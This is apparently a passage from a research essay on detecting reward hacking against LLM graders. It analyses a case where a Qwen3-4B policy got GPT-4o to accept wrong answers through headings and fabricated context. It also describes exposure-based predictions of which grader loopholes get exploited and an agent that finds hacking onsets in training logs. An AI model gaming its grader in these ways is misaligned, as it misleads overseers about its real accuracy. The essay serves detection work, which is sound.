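Nobody has yet published a contrastive test of this kind for prose. The existing documents describe an automated code grader, not a language model judging an essay. The o3 checkpoints came from a single run, had no safety training, and were never released. Finetuning on fictional documents may change more than the intended belief. A scan of about 80,000 samples found only one in which a model wrote that the planted information might be false, but the scan would miss unstated disbelief.

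To test length, one set of documents could describe an LLM grader that rewards full answers and users who want short ones, and the other set could describe the reverse. A ratio suits length better than a difference in percentages. If the copy finetuned on the first set averages 420 words and the other copy averages 300 on the same prompts, belief about the grader makes answers 40 per cent longer. The researchers would also need to compare the content of the answers, because some of the extra words might add information. Both sets of documents should have the same average length and layout, since finetuning on longer documents may itself make a model write longer answers.

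Phrasing is easier to count. Researchers could measure the share of answers that contain a claim to have followed every instruction, or that open with praise for the question. Both sets of documents would have to describe these phrases about equally often, without being written in that style.

Such a gap would still miss grader-directed writing that has become a habit. Suppose both copies average 250 words before training against an LLM grader and 420 words afterwards. The gap is zero both times, even though training has lengthened the answers. If the copies instead average 420 and 250 words after training, the extra length depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. Researchers would therefore have to run the test before and after training and report the average length as well as the gap.

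## Detecting grader-directed writing in outputs and training logs

Contrastive tests need dozens of finetuned copies of a model, so a developer who sees a suspicious training curve usually starts by examining the answers the policy has already written. Jinyan Su's April 2026 post *When the Judge Gets Played* describes one such investigation. Some of its checks are convincing, but others are weaker evidence than they seem.

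### A score that rose too fast

Su was training models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at mathematics or factual questions. The 16 GRPO runs covered every combination of four base models and four reward mixtures. In 12 of them, some or all of the reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to factual questions from HotpotQA with the correct answers. Answers it labelled correct earned 1, and all others earned 0. GPT-4o also scored the policies on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that none of the runs trained on.

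Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Su trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o judged around 5 per cent of the model's SimpleQA answers correct. Over the next few hundred steps, that figure rose to about 95 per cent, and the HotpotQA score rose from about 30 to 95 per cent.

The sudden jump made Su suspicious. A stronger reason for suspicion is that SimpleQA tests particular facts, which a small model can hardly learn by practising on other questions. The grader, GPT-4o, was also given the correct answer each time, so the policy had apparently found a way to get it to accept wrong answers.

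### Matching answers against the reference

Su searched each response for the reference answer or its significant words. The table converts the published percentages into counts out of 150 SimpleQA questions.

| Policy | Judged correct | Contains the reference | Judged correct without containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 47 | 10 | 40 |
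| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 6 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-4o judged 31.3 per cent of the suspicious policy's responses correct, but only 6.7 per cent of all its responses contained the reference. Su's summary of the post mistakenly gives 6.7 per cent as the share of "correct" responses that contained it. Of the 47 responses that GPT-4o accepted, 7 (15 per cent) contained the reference, which still supports Su's conclusion.

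Su treats the other 40 accepted responses as wrong. A word search can't quite establish this, because a correct response may use a different name or spelling. Among the three other policies, 5 of the 21 accepted responses also lacked the reference, so the search may well miss some correct answers, but it would have to miss a far larger share to explain 40 out of 47. The search can also count wrong responses as correct, since a longer response is more likely to contain the right words by chance. That would have helped the suspicious policy, whose responses were much longer, yet they matched the reference no more often than the untrained model's did.

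The result on HotpotQA was similar, with 50.7 per cent judged correct and 16.0 per cent containing the reference.

The fall from 95 to 31.3 per cent is harder to explain. The higher figure comes from the training curve, and the lower one from a fixed set of 150 questions at the end of training. Su does not explain the difference, but the policy may have drifted from its most successful style, or the two evaluations may have used different settings. All the checks in the post use the later answers, so they can't show what the policy was writing when GPT-4o accepted nearly everything. Anyone who sees a jump like this should save the answers from the peak.

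### Regrading the same answers

GPT-4o's labels were partly random, so a single grading run could in principle have inflated the score. Su had it grade the same SimpleQA responses five more times. The scores ranged from 32.0 to 34.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and between 95 and 97 per cent of individual responses got the same label every time. Randomness in the grading therefore did not produce the result.

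Regrading with the same model repeats any bias it has, so this check can't show that the labels are right. The 0.9 points measure only how much GPT-4o's grading varies on these 150 questions. A different 150 could easily give a different score. The 95 per cent interval is about 24 to 39 per cent for 47 out of 150, and about 3 to 10 per cent for the untrained model's 8 out of 150. The sample is large enough to show that GPT-4o treated the two models very differently, but far too small to show whether the drop from 12 to 10 matches means the policy lost any knowledge.

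### Counting headings and "Key context" sections

Su then read some of the responses and counted the features that stood out. On HotpotQA, 59 per cent of the hacked policy's responses contained third-level markdown headings, compared with at most 22 per cent in any other run. A "Key context" section appeared in 55 per cent, compared with at most 13 per cent in the other runs. The hacked policy's responses also used more bold type and bullet points.

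Headings and bold type don't change the factual content, as Su says of all these features, but a "Key context" section adds claims, and Su describes these sections as fabricated. An invented background fact that fits a wrong answer might persuade a grader in a way that a heading could not. The policy adopted the headings and the invented context together, so the counts alone can't show which influenced the grader.

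The saved responses could help to separate the effect of a third-level heading from that of a context section at no extra cost. About four in ten of the policy's HotpotQA responses had no such heading. One could take the wrong answers and compare how often GPT-4o accepted those with only a heading, only a context section, both or neither.

### Reformatting the same answers

In Su's most ambitious check, GPT-4o added headings, bullets and more structure to responses from several policies, all versions of Qwen3-4B, and then graded the rewrites. It was told to leave the answers unchanged. Su repeated this with a second rewriter, which the post labels "GPT-5 (o3)", although GPT-5 and o3 are different models.

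| Training | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3% | 14.7% | not given |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| None | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
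| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Rewriting always raised the ordinary policies' scores, by 7 to 17 points. Su concludes that GPT-4o is biased towards structured answers. According to Su, the hacked policy's score barely changed because its answers were already in the style GPT-4o rates highest, and its high scores came entirely from its formatting.

The table supports only part of this. The hacked policy gained 10 points on SimpleQA when GPT-4o did the rewriting, almost as much as the ordinary policies, so it had not reached the best possible style there. Its three losses were 2, 6 and 8 questions out of 150, which could be chance. Rewriting the untrained model's answers closed only a quarter to just over half of the gap to the hacked policy. Either the policy had found a much more effective layout than the rewriters had, or something besides layout was helping it.

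The rewriters may also have changed the content, since a capable model tidying up a wrong answer may correct it or add a relevant fact without being asked. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a study of reward models, rewriting reversed a criticism in a film review. The original review praised the film's craft but called the story a jumble of subplots. A model rewrote the review to be negative, then rewrote that version to be positive again, and the final text praised "a rich tapestry of subplots".

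Su could have checked whether the rewriter added facts by searching the rewritten answers for the reference, but reports no such search. The double rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues used would be a better control, because any fact the rewriter added the first time would probably be in both versions.

The most informative experiment would have rewritten the hacked policy's answers as plain sentences. If layout explains the policy's score, the score should then fall to roughly the level of the untrained model. If it stays high until someone also deletes the "Key context" sections, the invented context was raising it. Adding structure to answers that are already full of it tests neither explanation.

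Together, the checks provide strong evidence that the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted. It is plausible that it did so purely through formatting, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### What one run can support

Only one of the 12 runs that included a GPT-4o reward for HotpotQA answers went wrong. If all 12 had the same chance of going wrong, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 38 per cent. The sweep has only one run for each combination, so it can't establish that Qwen3-4B is unusually prone to the problem or that mixing in other rewards prevents it.

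Repeating a training run with a different random seed may give a different result. Wang trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against the same 7-billion-parameter grader four times, changing only the seed. In one run, the policy had overcome half of the grader's initial resistance to wrong answers by step 119. The other three runs ended after 150 to 250 steps without reaching that point. A developer who had run only one of the four could have concluded that the grader was safe or unsafe, depending on the seed.

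### Changing the grading prompt

After the incident, Su replaced the grading prompt. The old one was long, with worked examples and rules for special cases such as typos and hedged answers. With the new five-line prompt, the grader judges whether the predicted answer means the same as the correct one. Su also set the grader's sampling temperature to zero, which makes its labels nearly deterministic, and reduced the possible labels from three to two. Su has since trained many more configurations and has not seen the hacking again.

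The clean runs with the new prompt are encouraging, but 11 of the 12 runs with the old prompt showed no hacking either. If the old rate was 1 in 12 and the new prompt did not change it, 12 further runs would all look clean 35 per cent of the time. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent would take 35 clean runs, and Su does not say how many runs used the new prompt. The later runs were also not a controlled repeat of the one that failed. Su uses the new prompt for both training and evaluation, so a policy that gradually learned to fool it would appear to be improving.

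Grading the hacked policy's saved answers with the new prompt is a test that takes much less compute. If GPT-4o accepts about 7 per cent of the SimpleQA answers, the new prompt resists at least this exploit.

Even a prompt with serious flaws can go unexploited for a long time, because the policy has to stumble on a flaw before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from its exposure:

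$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a given pattern, and FPR is how often the grader wrongly accepts that pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2 per cent of answers and is wrongly accepted 60 per cent of the time produces about three undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that is wrongly accepted 95 per cent of the time but appears in only one answer per thousand produces about one every four steps.

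Twelve of the 36 main runs led to exploitation. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that fooled the grader most often came first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group and so gets a large advantage. A lack of observed exploitation may therefore mean that the grader is sound, that the policy rarely produces what would fool it, or that the training problems were too easy.

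The same calculation could serve as an audit before training. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers, about 5 per cent of the number in one run, to estimate how often the starting policy produced each pattern. But the developer needs a list of suspicious patterns, and a style like the one in Su's run might not be on it. Lyu and colleagues also made the patterns artificially common by fine-tuning the policy to produce them. Before this fine-tuning, the policy had produced any of them only 19 times in 174,760 answers, and the runs without it showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

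### An agent that reads training logs

Su's investigation began because someone noticed an odd curve. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent to find such cases automatically. They tested it in CHERRL, their environment with planted grader preferences, on the six runs where hacking occurred and they had already determined when it began.

For each saved answer, the agent can see the training step, the prompt, the rubric, the answer and the training score, but not the clean score, the planted bonus or the onset step. It can read samples, count phrases and write its own Python analyses. It then reports an onset step with supporting evidence.

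In a successful search, the agent samples answers from across the run and looks for a feature that becomes more common. It then measures how often that feature appears at widely spaced steps and closely examines the stretch where the frequency rises. In one trace, the agent noticed that more and more answers ended with "feel free" and dated the change to step 91, which matched the reference onset exactly.

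The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, which had the same files but no special tools or search procedure. They also tested a fixed monitor that judged 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three answers from each. The monitor read the policy's written reasoning as well as its final answers. Errors in the table are totals over the six runs, except for the monitor, whose totals cover only the three runs in which it found anything. Costs are averages over four runs.

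| Detector | Error from onset step | Error outside onset range | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor, Qwen3.5-plus | 217 | 172 | 3 | $0.003 |

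The detection agent was off by an average of 20 steps per run. Most of that error came from the run with a planted layout, where it was 82 steps late but still inside the onset range, because the layout spread so gradually. In the other five runs, it was off by 4 to 16 steps.

The detection agent's lead over Claude Code, the general coding agent, depends on one of the six runs. Its total error was 78 steps lower when both used the same underlying model. In the run where the grader favoured words such as "empower", Claude Code was 104 steps late and the detection agent 16. Over the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly more accurate, with a total error of 94 steps against 104. The detection agent's special tools and procedure may well help, but six runs are too few to be sure.

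The fixed monitor missed all three runs on medical questions. A reply that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal on its own, and only a comparison with earlier answers shows that the policy now ends most replies that way. Showing the monitor the training scores did not help. The monitor also read only about 100,000 tokens per run, compared with 1.7 million for the detection agent, so some of the difference in results may come from the amount of text read rather than the method.

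The agent was better at identifying when a change happened than what had changed. In the run with a planted preference for "feel free", it labelled the problem as length inflation, even though it cited the phrase as evidence. With a different underlying model, it labelled self-praise as a formatting template. A developer who relied on these labels to fix the grader might fix the wrong thing.

All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Answers change during any successful training run, and an agent looking for a suspicious trend may find one even in a run without hacking. The two CHERRL runs in which the policy never learned to exploit the bonus would be natural test cases for this.

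### Six checks in order of cost

A team training against an LLM grader can start with simple checks and move to more demanding ones. It needs to save answers from the starting model and throughout the run, along with each answer's training step, prompt and score. The team can use these checks to look for grader-directed writing and its effects, but it would need a contrastive test, such as the grader gap, to learn whether the policy writes that way because of what it believes about its grader.

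1. Plot length and layout against the training score, separately for each task. This takes only a short script. It would have caught the headings in Su's run. It would also have caught the change in the Indic model that Raj and colleagues trained, which began to wrap short extracted phrases in whole sentences, provided that the plot included such a task. It would have missed the errors in Wang's run with a grader smaller than the policy, where the answers that fooled the grader averaged 186 tokens and the others 183. In Zhou's self-play experiments with Qwen3, the accepted errors even became shorter.

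2. Compare answers of equal length. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a simple method, which is to fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the new policy's answer wins from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then read off the prediction at a ratio of 1. Suppose the fitted log-odds are −1.3 plus 1.2 times the ratio. The new policy wins 62 per cent of the time when its answers are 1.5 times as long, but only 48 per cent at equal length. The estimate depends on the regression being right, and it becomes a guess if few pairs are close in length. Dubois and colleagues also tried averaging the win rate over pairs where the model's answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter, but their own regression did better on every measure they compared. A length correction did catch the policy that Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained without a length penalty. It would have missed ChatGPT's goblins,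 since a favourite word adds almost no length.

3. Regrade a fixed set of answers with a grader from another family. As in the runs by Yang and colleagues, the warning sign is scores that move in opposite directions, not a large gap. At the 20-fold price of their second grader, regrading 300 answers costs about as much as 6,000 training gradings. For training with rubrics, the self-internalization gap can give a similar warning without a second grader. Regrading exposed the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini. It would have missed the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against reasoning graders, which fooled stronger graders too. It would also have missed many of the errors in Zhou's experiment, because graders from other families accepted them.

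4. Ask a strong grader which answer is better overall, without showing it the rubric. The starting model's answers make a good comparison. This check caught the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a strong grader, which had improved by the rubric but lost most of the rubric-free comparisons. Rubric-free ratings of overall quality fell in all four of their main runs, and even the policy that came closest to its starting model won only 37.6 per cent of the time. However, the check would have missed the invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which did well on Arena-Hard, itself a rubric-free comparison.

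5. Check facts against references. For short answers with known solutions, a word search costs almost nothing, and a team that has such questions should run it first. For long answers, someone has to pick out the claims and verify them, which is why this check comes so late in the list. A word search exposed the wrong answers in Su's run, and a hidden exact-match check exposed those in Zhou's. The same search would have missed the damage to the Indic model, whose longer answers still contained the right phrase.

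6. Have people read samples from early, middle and late in training. If a habit appears in 20 per cent of answers, 20 random samples have a 99 per cent chance of including it. For a habit in 5 per cent of answers, the chance is 64 per cent, and it takes about 60 samples to reach 95. People can judge such habits consistently once they know what to look for. When five of the CHERRL researchers independently rated how strongly a given habit showed in 120 answers, without knowing the training step, all five agreed on 85 of them and at least four agreed on 101. Reading is how Liu and colleagues discovered the invented refusals that their reference grader had scored so highly. But readers who judge only how convincing an answer sounds can be misled too, as the raters were in the work by Wen and colleagues. For factual or mathematical answers, at least some readers therefore need to work out the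 answer themselves before they look at the policy's.
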